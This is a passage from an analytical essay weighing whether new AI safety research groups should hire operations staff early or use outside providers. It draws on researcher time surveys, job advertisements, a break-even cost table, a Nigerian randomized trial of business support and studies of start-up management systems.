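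Experience has been less encouraging than the researchers' estimates. *A Survey of Research Administrators* (Schiller and LeMire, 2023) points out that most research universities employ dedicated teams to support grants, but that researchers' share of the work did not fall. Universities' internal rules often require the researcher to take part anyway. The article also states that universities raised their own spending by $7 billion between 2010 and 2017 to expand research support, but elsewhere it describes the same sum as spending on research in general, so it is unclear how much paid for administrators. Federal rules multiplied over the same years, and the load might have grown faster without the extra staff.

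The amount of research a university does seems to matter a little, since researchers at universities with the most research reported losing less time than those at universities with less. Leonard (2020), in *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, gives 44.6% for Virginia Commonwealth University and 46.6% for others in its category, against 44.3% overall. The differences are small, and only 92 people answered at his university. He also asked his colleagues whether about 45% felt right to them, which is a fair question because the figure depends on people remembering how they spent a year.

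A founder could get a better figure by keeping a log for a month. It should separate fundraising, legal and financial work, and managing people, because a provider can take over most of the legal and financial work but much less of the fundraising or management. A founder who is about to hire should repeat the log a few months later, when the new staff have brought contracts, questions and payroll problems.

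## The proposal to hire for operations earlier

The university researchers in those surveys already had administrators, but a new AI safety group has to decide whether to pay for one. Several people in the field argue that it should hire one sooner than founders usually plan to. They disagree about how soon, and about whether the work should go to an employee, a cofounder or an outside firm.

### Four versions of the proposal

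One version of the proposal began as a comment on a post about the working methods of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong. The commenter had seen many new projects started by people who were fresh out of college or had spent their whole careers in academia. They expected many of these projects to go from one emergency to the next and eventually dissolve. The commenter wrote that if they were starting an organization, hiring an operations person would be their top priority. They added that this need not be the first hire, because good candidates are scarce and a founder will probably have to do much of the work anyway.

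Someone who had worked on such projects then listed what bad operations had looked like: too many meetings, tasks that belonged to nobody, friends who didn't want to tell one another what to do, and changes of software on a whim. These are management problems, not payroll or tax problems, so part of the case for an early operations hire is a case for a manager. A founder should work out which of the two is missing before writing the job advertisement.

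In *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, the operations specialist who described four first-year traps recommends bringing in one person from the start whose job is to build the organization around the researcher. The organization needn't pay a full salary for this, and she has worked as a fractional chief operating officer, an executive who works for an organization part of the week.

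Others would make that person a cofounder. An organizer of MATS thinks pairing a strong technical founder with a strong operations founder is a good way to start many organizations, although everyone in a small start-up ends up doing a bit of everything. Timaeus began roughly like this, with one of the four people on its core team responsible for operations and finances. A cofounder has more reason than an employee to stay through a bad year, but is much harder to replace, as Coordinal's two splits showed.

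The cheapest version is to use a provider first and hire later, as Formation Research did. *How to Hire a Team*, a piece of general advice from January 2026, similarly advises founders to start with contractors who do well-defined jobs. If that is not enough, it recommends hiring one trusted generalist to find and support the contractors, and only then a team, kept as small as possible.

### Why founders wait

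Most founders of research groups are researchers, and the field gives them little reason to think about anything but research. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by the same MATS organizer, who declares an interest, argues that researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than people who build organizations. It names eight successful founders who have kept research-heavy roles. The essay is about founders and people who run training programs, but if they rank below researchers, administrative staff presumably rank lower still.

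The claim about pay doesn't hold everywhere. In early 2025 Timaeus advertised research posts at $70,000 to $140,000, and a few months later it offered an operations director $135,000 to $162,000. The ranges aren't fully comparable, because the research posts were open to people with less experience and people living in cheaper places.

Good operations work is also hard to see. A program and operations manager at an AI safety incubator points out that nobody thanks you for a catering order that goes smoothly, but everyone hears about a dietary requirement you forgot. Similarly, a founder whose payroll has never failed can easily forget that someone works to keep it running.

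There is little evidence that AI safety funders dislike overhead, though founders sometimes say they do. The MATS organizer accuses grantmakers of holding back the growth of new organizations, sometimes deliberately, but that complaint is about growth in general. Coefficient Giving did not give the half-time chief operating officer as its reason for turning down Coordinal's last budget, and it helped pay for the Centre for Effective Altruism to leave its sponsor. However, a founder who expects funders to object may cut the post before applying, and then it would not appear in any rejection letter.

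Finally, some founders wait because they can't find anyone. This is the reason with the most published evidence behind it.

### How scarce the candidates are

The guide from 80,000 Hours bases its claim that senior operations posts are the hardest to fill on two surveys. One is probably 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which surveyed 38 people running what 80,000 Hours calls top organizations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Only the first group has much to do with operations, and the published summary doesn't include how many of the 38 mentioned each. The other survey came from a grantmaker, and 80,000 Hours doesn't give its sample or its questions.

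These employers also want people more senior than a group of five needs. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls for people who have managed and grown a team of 30 or more. An organization that plans to grow from 40 staff to 80, as at least one AI safety nonprofit does, needs someone with that experience, but a new group mostly needs someone to run payroll and follow up on contracts.

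In April 2026 two organizations that run talent programs described the shortage in more detail. They used the word "generalists" for program managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders and other people who run things without doing the research. By their account, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A non-research post may get hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five come from people who meet the core requirements (commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety and general competence). They counted around 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year, and about seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 fellows.

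These figures come from two years of running programs, the organizations' own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior people, so they are informed estimates rather than counts of applications. The two organizations were also announcing a three-month residency for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage.

For finance, legal and human resources work, which their post calls "hard ops", they think an experienced professional with no background in AI safety will usually do. People who can manage programs or find talent are scarce. 80,000 Hours agrees that the bar for knowledge of the field tends to be lower when a role has a clear scope. A founder who needs a bookkeeper can therefore recruit from the whole labor market, despite talk of a talent shortage.

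A smaller interview study from 2026 had more mixed results. Its two authors approached about 20 organizations and completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. Most of the organizations worked on governance or on building the field, so technical research groups were badly underrepresented. Several people said open hiring rounds had brought few usable applicants, and most relied on personal connections. But the leader of one small research organization said operations hiring was not among their main problems, since a referral had recently solved it. Another described a senior recruit with no AI safety experience who learned enough in weeks and greatly improved the organization's efficiency. A commenter who has run a small AI safety group doubted that weeks would normally be enough without much individual mentoring.

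The authors were generalists trying to enter the field, and they said this made them inclined to see a gap. That spring they also gave feedback on a broader review, whose author had interviewed five senior operations professionals and read everything she could find on the subject from the previous three years. She reached much the same conclusion about senior operators but warned that a few prolific writers had produced most of her sources. There are therefore fewer independent observations than posts.

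*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* sorted three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board by the skills employers asked for. Leadership posts most often combined management with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little. The postings show founders what established employers look for in a leader, but not how long the posts stayed empty or at what stage in an organization's life they were created.

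### When some groups hired

Few groups publish the date of their first operations hire, so the timing has to come from job advertisements and announcements. Timaeus advertised for an operations director on 22 May 2025, about 19 months after its launch, when it had a research team of 14. Timaeus' *Director of Operations* asked for at least five years' experience, including two in a leadership role. The duties included budgets, expense claims, visas, staff retreats and dealings with fiscal sponsors. The group warned that it probably could not sponsor a US visa for the post. It hoped to finish hiring by 11 July, seven weeks after the advertisement appeared.

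Timaeus did have someone on operations during those 19 months. A core team member handled them at the launch and still had the title of director of operations and finances in early 2025. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. By August 2025 he was Timaeus's director of engineering. This fits the usual argument for hiring quite well, since a technically skilled person seems to have been freed for technical work. But Timaeus also grew to 14 researchers while a host and one of its own people covered operations, and there is no public sign that this went badly.

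Other dated cases come later in an organization's growth. FAR.AI, founded in July 2022, already had more than 25 staff when it advertised for a Chief Operating Officer (COO). The Center for AI Safety (2026), a San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit, announced a vice president of operations that June, who had previously worked at Google and had nearly two decades' experience helping organizations grow. Both organizations may have hired operations staff earlier, and large groups are more likely to advertise widely. Effective Ventures, whose British charity had no finance team until 2022, is the clearest case of hiring too late, but it was handling over £100 million a year by then.

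### What scarcity can't show

When operations posts are hard to fill, employers want more operations staff than they can get at the salaries and standards they have set. People who favor early hiring often cite this shortage as support, but it doesn't show what would have happened to a five-person group that filled such a post a year earlier.

A new group's need for operations staff depends on its work, just as its need for Mandarin speakers does. The 38 leaders also found Mandarin speakers hard to recruit, but nobody takes this as a reason for every new group to hire one in its first year.

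The scarcity of suitable candidates may even be a reason not to hire early. If only a handful apply, the founder spends longer searching and is more likely to settle for someone weak. Experienced operators may also do more good at an organization of 50 people than at one of five. On the other hand, if the search takes six months, that is a reason to start it six months before the work becomes unmanageable.

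Testing whether early hiring helps would require following similar groups that hired operations staff at different times and comparing their research, finances and legal problems. A simple comparison of early and late hirers would mislead, because a group with a large grant can afford both an operations manager and better researchers. Nobody has published even that simple comparison for AI safety groups.

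### A break-even calculation

A founder still has to decide, and rough arithmetic helps. Suppose five researchers each spend six hours a week on administration, or 30 hours between them. An operations hire takes over 80% of this, which is 24 hours, but needs three hours a week of a researcher's supervision. The group gains 21 hours a week. If an hour of research is worth $90 and the year has 50 working weeks:

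21 × 50 × $90 = $94,500

If the hire costs $130,000 a year, the group is $35,500 short. The hire pays for itself only if it also prevents losses averaging more than $35,500 a year.

That is a lot for a small group. The four-person charity's payroll failures cost about $33,500, and preventing a loss of that size every year would not quite close the gap. A crisis that stopped all five researchers from working for a month would cost about $75,000 at the same hourly value, so the hire would have to prevent roughly one such crisis every two years.

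Suppose the group instead pays a provider $40,000 a year to take over half the work, or 15 hours a week, and spends one hour a week supervising. The 14 hours saved each week are worth $63,000 a year, which leaves the group $23,000 ahead before counting any disasters avoided. The hire would be the better choice only if they prevented at least $58,500 more in losses a year than the provider. The $40,000 is probably a high estimate, since Impact Ops took in about $20,000 per client over two years.

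The table repeats the calculation for other team sizes and other values of an hour. It shows the yearly gain or loss after paying for the help, not counting any losses the help prevents.

| Researchers | Value of an hour | Operations hire ($130,000) | Provider ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 | −$95,800 | −$16,000 |
| 3 | $90 | −$78,700 | −$4,000 |
| 3 | $150 | −$44,500 | +$20,000 |
| 5 | $60 | −$67,000 | +$2,000 |
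| 5 | $90 | −$35,500 | +$23,000 |
| 5 | $150 | +$27,500 | +$65,000 |
| 8 | $60 | −$23,800 | +$29,000 |
| 8 | $90 | +$29,300 | +$63,500 |
| 8 | $150 | +$135,500 | +$132,500 |

If an hour is worth $90, the hire pays for itself only with at least seven researchers. With five researchers, the hire pays for itself once an hour is worth about $124, while the provider does so at $57. The hire beats the provider only in the row with eight researchers and an hour worth $150.

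The table understates the provider's cost for larger teams, because a real provider would charge more for eight people than for five. If the fee rises in proportion, at $8,000 per researcher, the two options cost the same at between eight and nine researchers, assuming a rate of $90 an hour. At that size, the work fills one employee's week. The operations manager at the incubator advises operations staff to plan for no more than 80% of their time, since something always goes wrong. By that rule, one person already reaches capacity at six or seven researchers.

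The value of an hour is the hardest number to defend. A working year of 2,000 hours at $90 comes to $180,000, which is more than the top research salary Timaeus advertised in 2025. A founder who thinks the research is worth far more than it costs will choose a higher figure, and can justify almost any hire that way. Using any such figure also means assuming that researchers spend the hours they get back on research, though some of that time will go to other meetings.

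The share of the work that a hire can take over matters just as much. University researchers expected adequate help to remove only about a quarter of their administrative load. If the same were true here, the hire would save $20,250 and the provider $29,250, and neither would save enough to cover its cost. Small AI safety groups can probably delegate more, because few face federal grant rules, but 80% is optimistic for a group whose administration is mostly fundraising and managing people.

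The result also depends on how much the hire costs. Timaeus offered at least $135,000 before payroll taxes and benefits for its director in Berkeley, so $130,000 would not have been enough. In London, someone earning £60,000, the bottom of the range Impact Ops once advertised, would cost about $92,500 with National Insurance and a minimum pension, just under the $94,500 saved. But London researchers usually earn less too, and valuing their time at a lower rate could eliminate the gain.

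The calculation undervalues a full-time hire in a group of five researchers, because it counts the 24 hours of work the employee takes over each week and treats the other 16 paid hours as worth nothing. If the employee spent those hours on events, recruitment or grant reports, and that work was worth only its cost of $65 an hour, it would add $52,000 a year and turn the shortfall into a surplus of $16,500. The group could instead hire someone half-time. At $65,000 a year for 20 hours a week, with the same three hours of supervision, the surplus would be $11,500. A five-person group has roughly enough work for a half-time post, like the one in Coordinal's last budget.

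The result also depends on how much time researchers spend on administration. The 30 hours a week assume five researchers spending six hours each. At $90 an hour, the full-time hire breaks even if each researcher spends eight hours a week, and the provider breaks even if each spends four.

### Objections and replies

Many new groups cannot afford a full-time hire. At $130,000, one employee would have used up nearly all of Timaeus's first grant. Sam Altman, while chairman of Y Combinator, a program that invests in young companies, told founders not to hire at all if they could help it. Holloway's *Do You Need to Hire?* quotes him as saying that employees are expensive, complicate communication and make it harder to change direction. Lack of funding is a good reason not to take on a salary, but someone still has to file the payroll return. Timaeus managed with a host and a member of its core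 team.

Altman based his advice on seeing that the most successful companies in his program had waited a relatively long time to hire. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because very capable founders may be able to wait longer and also be more likely to succeed. He was also talking about employees of every kind. Although a group saves money by delaying its third researcher, it may owe a penalty if it delays its tax registration.

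Some people worry that an operations manager in a team of five will invent work. Policies, approval forms and planning meetings all take up researchers' time, and a group that is still testing its idea may abandon most of them. This is a real risk, particularly if the manager comes from a much larger organization. A founder can limit it by agreeing with the manager on a short list of duties at the start, such as payroll, tax, insurance, contracts and a monthly budget, and by asking the manager to justify anything that adds a task for the researchers. Some of the bad operations in the Lightcone discussion came from too little structure, so even a small team needs some.

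A member of Lightcone's team objected to the idea of an "ops person". Everyone there is a generalist who can be given any task, though each task has one named owner. In this person's experience, when a leader says that operations are someone else's responsibility, there is often a disaster somewhere that the leader can't fix. They would bet more heavily on a new organization whose cofounders can each do all the work, and advise founders to keep working until they have those skills themselves.

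This is right about oversight, because a US director can be personally liable for unpaid payroll tax and so has to be able to check the work, though they don't need to know how to prepare the return. A founder might run the first payroll alongside a provider, write down the steps and then hand payroll over. Lightcone's approach suits Lightcone, which runs events and a website, better than a research group whose members were hired for their mathematics. The same person acknowledged that research organizations tend to divide the work more sharply, but had seen this cause serious problems in several of them.

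They also worried about the operations hire leaving. Someone who doesn't understand the mission may lose interest and leave the group with systems that nobody else understands. The interview study describes the same problem at a longer-lived organization, which after six years had no record of how it had made its decisions. A newcomer had to piece the history together by tracking down former staff. The obvious remedy is to write instructions for each recurring task, which is easy while the operations hire is still there.

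A weak hire is probably the most expensive mistake, because the group pays the salary and loses time to supervision. If the person takes over only 40% of the administration and needs eight hours of supervision a week, the five researchers gain four hours a week between them. Those hours are worth $18,000 a year, while the hire costs $130,000. One reader of *How to Hire a Team* called their first hire a terrible mistake, made worse only by not letting her go soon enough.

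A group can reduce this risk by starting with a part-time or fixed-term contract. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contracting is an underused, low-risk way for both sides to find out whether they suit each other. A practical test also helps. Timaeus paid applicants $30 an hour for a two- to four-hour exercise based on the job. Of the people interviewed in 2026, the one who had done the most hiring found nonprofit experience the best sign of a good operations recruit, because people with that experience already know about funding cycles and legal duties. A researcher can also check for it on a CV without being able to judge operations work.

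## A randomized experiment and studies of start-up companies

The break-even calculation depends on guesses about how much work an operations hire or a provider takes over. Founders' accounts can't confirm those guesses, because each founder tried one arrangement and doesn't know how the same year would have gone with another. A trial that randomly assigned different kinds of help to similar organizations could provide better evidence, and the closest one took place among small firms in Nigeria.

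### Four kinds of help for 753 firms

In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (2022), Stephen Anderson, a marketing professor, and David McKenzie, a World Bank economist, tested whether business owners should learn finance and marketing themselves or get someone else to do the work. The World Bank funded the government program in which the trial took place. In VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021), they report that about half of Nigerian firms with 10 to 20 workers have someone other than the owner in charge of finance, marketing or both. They wanted to know whether smaller firms would gain by putting someone else in charge sooner, which is close to the question AI safety founders face.

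The firms had 2 to 15 workers and operated in Lagos or Abuja. Half were in light manufacturing, and the rest were in computing, hospitality, entertainment or construction. Nearly all the owners had a university-level education, and the average firm made about $1,000 a month in profit. Firms had to score between 5 and 8 out of 10 for their existing business practices, according to the trial's data record, *Growth & Employment Program* (McKenzie and Anderson, 2021). This left out the most chaotic firms, which might have gained the most.

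The researchers divided the firms at random into five groups of about 150. One was a control group that got nothing. The others got these offers:

| Group | Offer | Cost per firm | Business practices | Sales, profits and jobs after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours of online lessons and 12 days in a classroom for the owner | $2,000 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over six to nine months | $4,000 | Improved | Improved |
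| Insourcing | Help to recruit a full-time specialist, and a shrinking share of the wage for eight months | About $2,000 | Improved | Unclear |
| Outsourcing | A shrinking share of the fee for an outside specialist, usually one day a week for nine months | About $2,000 | Improved | Improved |

With 150 firms in each group, random assignment largely averages out differences in funding or type of work, which are the main weakness of comparing Coordinal with Formation Research. The control firms had also applied to the program, so they were presumably just as keen to grow. If the outsourcing group does better than the control group by more than chance would explain, the offer of outsourcing is the likely reason.

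Owners who have just taken a course may also claim to follow its advice even if they don't. To guard against this, the researchers checked 21 of the 41 practices they measured, for example by photographing a balance sheet or looking up the firm's website. People who didn't know which group a firm belonged to scored the quality of its online marketing. The profit figures still came from owners' answers. More than 86% of firms answered each of the two follow-up surveys, and response rates were similar in all five groups.

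### What the firms gained

Training the owner had no significant effect on the firms' practices. Insourcing and outsourcing raised firms' use of recommended marketing and digital marketing practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, or about one more practice on a list of ten. Some individual changes were larger. The World Bank's *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something*, McKenzie's own account of the trial, reports that firms were 20 to 23 points more likely to have a business page on Facebook.

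Two years after the program began, firms in the outsourcing group earned about $98 a month more in profit than they otherwise would have, roughly a tenth of the average profit at the start. At that rate, the extra profit covers the $1,315 subsidy in a little over 13 months and the full $2,000 cost in about 20. Sales and employment also rose, mainly because the specialists helped firms learn what customers wanted and reach more of them online.

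The result for insourcing, which matters most for the proposal to hire early, is much weaker. The data are consistent with an effect as large as that of outsourcing, but also with no effect. The researchers had planned for 2,000 firms, with 400 in each group, but program delays cut recruitment short. This left 150 firms per group and made the estimates about 1.6 times less precise than planned. The abstract of Anderson and McKenzie's working paper (2020) attributes faster growth in sales and profits to hiring and outsourcing together, which overstates the evidence for hiring. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarizes experiments on business support, ranks outsourcing first and hiring a worker last for their effect on business performance.

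The specialists' experience may explain some of the difference. The full-time recruits were about 29 years old on average and had three and a half years of work experience, according to Innovation Growth Lab. The outsourced specialists were about as experienced as the consultants, who averaged more than 12 years. The same subsidy therefore went toward either a relatively inexperienced full-time employee or an experienced specialist for one day a week. A five-person research group with $40,000 to spend faces much the same choice, and the trial gives it some reason to prefer the specialist. The trial provides little evidence about hiring an experienced operations director on a full salary, because none of the firms did that.

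Only about a third of the firms were still paying for the same service more than a year after the end of the subsidies, which had covered most of the price at first. Anderson and McKenzie take this as a sign that firms found the help useful, and these firms were also more likely than others to buy further services. Of the two-thirds that did not keep the service, some may have learned enough to carry on alone, and others may have decided it wasn't worth the price.

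### Other trials of outside help

VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs* (2025), a review that McKenzie co-wrote, describes the Nigerian consulting results as positive but imprecise, although the authors' earlier summary had called them statistically significant. It also finds that ordinary business training raises the profits of very small firms by 10–12% on average across many studies. The outsourced specialists in Nigeria therefore raised profits by no larger a percentage than training has elsewhere. This may be because training works better for self-employed traders than for graduates running eight-person firms.

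Outside help can also do harm. Karlan and colleagues offered consultants to small tailors in Ghana, and the tailors who took the advice earned less in the short term, then went back to their old methods. In Pulido's study of 190 firms in Venezuela, nine months of consulting helped those with ten or more workers stay in business but had no effect on the survival of smaller ones. That fits the break-even calculation, in which help covers its cost more easily as a team grows, though the Venezuelan firms were operating during an economic collapse.

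Other results are more encouraging. Bruhn and colleagues gave small firms in Puebla, Mexico, a consultant for four hours a week over a year. Five years later, the treated firms employed 57% more people than the control group. But the researchers could find employment records for only 57% of the firms, and only as group totals, so a few very successful companies may account for the difference. Among 1,098 women-owned firms in Peru, Martínez and colleagues found that consulting raised profits by 24%. Advising owners in groups of six or seven worked about as well as advising them one at a time, and cost $686 per firm instead of $1,285. Several new AI safety groups could share an adviser, particularly for questions they all have, such as how to register as an employer.

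One trial used start-ups with ambitious founders, who probably resemble AI safety founders more than tailors do. Gonzalez-Uribe and colleagues randomly assigned 305 Colombian start-ups to training in management or entrepreneurship. The management course covered efficient processes, and the other covered new products and changes of direction. The average company's sales grew faster after the management course, but the very best companies seemed to gain more from the entrepreneurial one. This gives some support to putting the idea ahead of the organization when the idea is exceptional, but most founders can't know in advance whether theirs is.

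VoxDev's 2025 review also helps explain why firms don't buy help that would benefit them. Colombian managers thought their firms were much better run than they were. In Nigeria, most small firms had never heard of most of the providers in their market, but when Anderson and McKenzie gave firms a list with quality ratings, the firms still didn't buy. Even a firm that has paid for help may not be able to tell whether it worked, because profits go up and down for many other reasons. Effects are often hard to detect even in studies with hundreds of firms. A founder who says that hiring an operations manager saved the organization, or that it was a waste, is judging from a single case.

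### Start-ups that organized early

Other researchers have followed young companies without running an experiment. Many of these companies were small teams of technical people in a new field, and in that respect they are closer to a research group. But a company that is doing well can afford more administrators, just as a group with a large grant can, so success may lead to hiring administrators rather than result from it. This reverse causation affects each study differently.

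Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, studied new internet companies between 1996 and 2001. Burns and Stalker had argued in 1961 that a loose organization, in which people share tasks informally, does best in a fast-changing industry. Sine and colleagues expected the opposite for new companies, because they have no routines yet and lose time working out who does what. They found that companies performed better when their founding teams had more formal and specialized roles and when more of their staff was administrative.

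This is evidence against the view of the Lightcone team member who wanted every cofounder to be able to do everything. Money could explain the finding on administrative staff, since a well-funded internet company in 1999 could hire both managers and better engineers. Money explains the finding on formal roles less well, because agreeing that one of four founders is responsible for finance costs nothing. But experienced founders might assign roles early and also run better companies for unrelated reasons. A new group can still copy the roles, as Timaeus did at its launch.

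*Management Control Systems in Early-Stage Startup Companies* (Davila and Foster, 2007) covers 46 management systems at 78 start-ups, mostly in information technology and biotechnology. The systems included budgets, hiring plans and ways of tracking profitability. According to Stanford GSB's *Smart Startups Don't Wait to Set Up Accounting Systems* (2005), about 200 executives answered questionnaires or gave interviews. Companies that set up financial systems quickly grew faster in revenue and staff, and their valuations rose more between investment rounds. Chief executives who adopted fewer systems also had shorter tenures.

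On average, these companies had no operating budget until about a year and a half after they were founded, and did not monitor their finances against a plan until three years or more after founding. Companies that hired a chief financial officer usually adopted these practices sooner, because the new officer brought systems from earlier jobs. AI safety founders who put off such work are therefore behaving like founders in general.

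Foster acknowledged that he and Davila could not prove whether growth or systems came first. He thought each led to the other, since growth tended to follow within a year of a company setting up its systems, and managers can rarely predict when growth will come. This argument is only partly convincing. Managers often know that a large customer is about to sign or that investors are about to pay, and a sensible manager would draw up a budget beforehand. Venture capital firms also chose companies they expected to grow and encouraged them to adopt budgets.

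According to a review of 46 studies published by Frankfurt School, a German business school, the costs of such systems in start-ups may exceed their benefits in the early stages of growth. Larger samples support the general link between good management and success, but not the timing. McKenzie and Woodruff surveyed small firms in seven countries on their business practices. In the three countries where they had data on the same firms over time, the better-run firms were more likely to survive and increased their sales faster, even after allowing for the owner's education and other characteristics.

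### How founders' early choices last

Administration may also be harder to add later than founders assume. *Building the iron cage* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 1999) used surveys and interviews to classify young California technology companies by how their founders had first thought they would retain staff, choose them and coordinate their work. Most companies fitted one of five models, called engineering, star, commitment, bureaucracy and autocracy. In a commitment company, staff stay because they feel they belong, and colleagues keep one another in line. A bureaucratic company relies on formal rules and procedures.

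Years later, companies whose founders had a bureaucratic model in mind employed more managers and administrators for their size than companies whose founders had a model based on commitment. The founders' model predicted this staffing better than the current chief executive's model did. Companies with more women early on had fewer managers.

Simple reverse causation is less of a worry here because later staffing can't have caused the founders' original ideas. But founders might have remembered their early plans in light of what the company became. Some kinds of business also need more managers whatever the founder believes, which the researchers tried to allow for by controlling for industry. The outcome was the number of administrators, so the paper does not show that having more of them is good.

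Follow-up work from the same Stanford project studied companies that changed their model. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that such changes made more staff leave, which hurt the company. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that changing the model destabilizes a young company more than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider. Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous.

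Reverse causation is plain here, because companies often tightened control when they were short of money and under pressure from investors to cut costs, and staff leave struggling companies anyway. Still, many AI safety groups look like star or commitment companies, held together by talented researchers and a shared mission. Such a group can probably add administration most safely by bringing in the parts that don't change how colleagues treat one another, such as payroll and bookkeeping, and by introducing approval rules while there are still few people to object. During a crisis, Effective Ventures had to write its rules on who could make which decisions, when a dozen projects were already used to working in their own ways.

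### Why charities' overhead figures don't help much

Comparing charities by the share of their spending that goes to administration, often called overhead, is difficult because overhead can rise as a result of a charity's troubles. US charities report this share in their annual returns, so it is easy to find. Suppose a group spends $500,000 a year, including $60,000 (12%) on administration. It then loses a grant and cuts its research, which reduces its total spending to $300,000. Its rent, insurance and accounting costs stay the same, so overhead rises to 20%. A researcher comparing this group with other charities might conclude that administration had caused its trouble.

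The figure also leaves out work that nobody records as administration. A founder who runs payroll while paid as a researcher, or a fiscal sponsor whose staff are not on the project's own books, can make a group's administration look smaller than it is. Finally, charities have no equivalent of sales for comparing a research lab with a food bank.

### From sales to research

The Nigerian trial is the strongest of these studies, but Anderson said in Texas McCombs' *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit?* that about 80% of the firms that could choose a specialist wanted a marketer. Even if all 300 or so firms in the two groups offered a specialist had accepted, only about 60 would have hired someone for finance. Nobody tested help with visas, contracts or a board. Consulting improved financial records, including income statements and balance sheets, more than the specialists did, so a research group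 with messy accounts may learn more from the consulting result than from the results for marketers.

Research groups also cannot easily recover the cost of help the way the Nigerian firms did. A marketer brings in customers, and the extra profit covers the fee. A research group gets its money from grants, so a provider who saves it 14 hours a week brings in no cash to pay the bill. The closest equivalent to a marketer is someone who helps with grant applications, which took up more than a third of the administrative time that university researchers reported in the faculty surveys. A founder who wants a return like that of the Nigerian firms might do better to delegate part of the fundraising than the payroll, although funders usually want to hear about research from the people doing it.

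Much of the benefit of legal and tax work also comes from preventing problems. A missed payroll deposit or a refused visa is rare in any one group, so even a large two-year trial could fail to detect a difference in how often they occur. And a group has to pay its taxes whether or not paying promptly improves its research. For this part of operations, the studies are relevant only to who should do the work.

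An expert who did the work achieved more than a course that taught the owner to do it. Of the findings, this one carries over best to young AI safety organizations, because it doesn't depend on the organization selling anything and it applies to researchers who are trying to learn employment law in the evenings.

A funder could test this by offering a provider's services to a random half of its new grantees and asking all of them to log their hours. Suppose researchers without help average six hours of administration a week, with a typical spread of four hours between groups. The trial would then need about 40 groups in each half to have a good chance of detecting a saving of two and a half hours a week. Helping 40 groups would cost $800,000 at $20,000 each, roughly what Impact Ops took in per client. Finding 80 new groups might take several years, and the trial would probably still be too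 small to show whether the help improved research.
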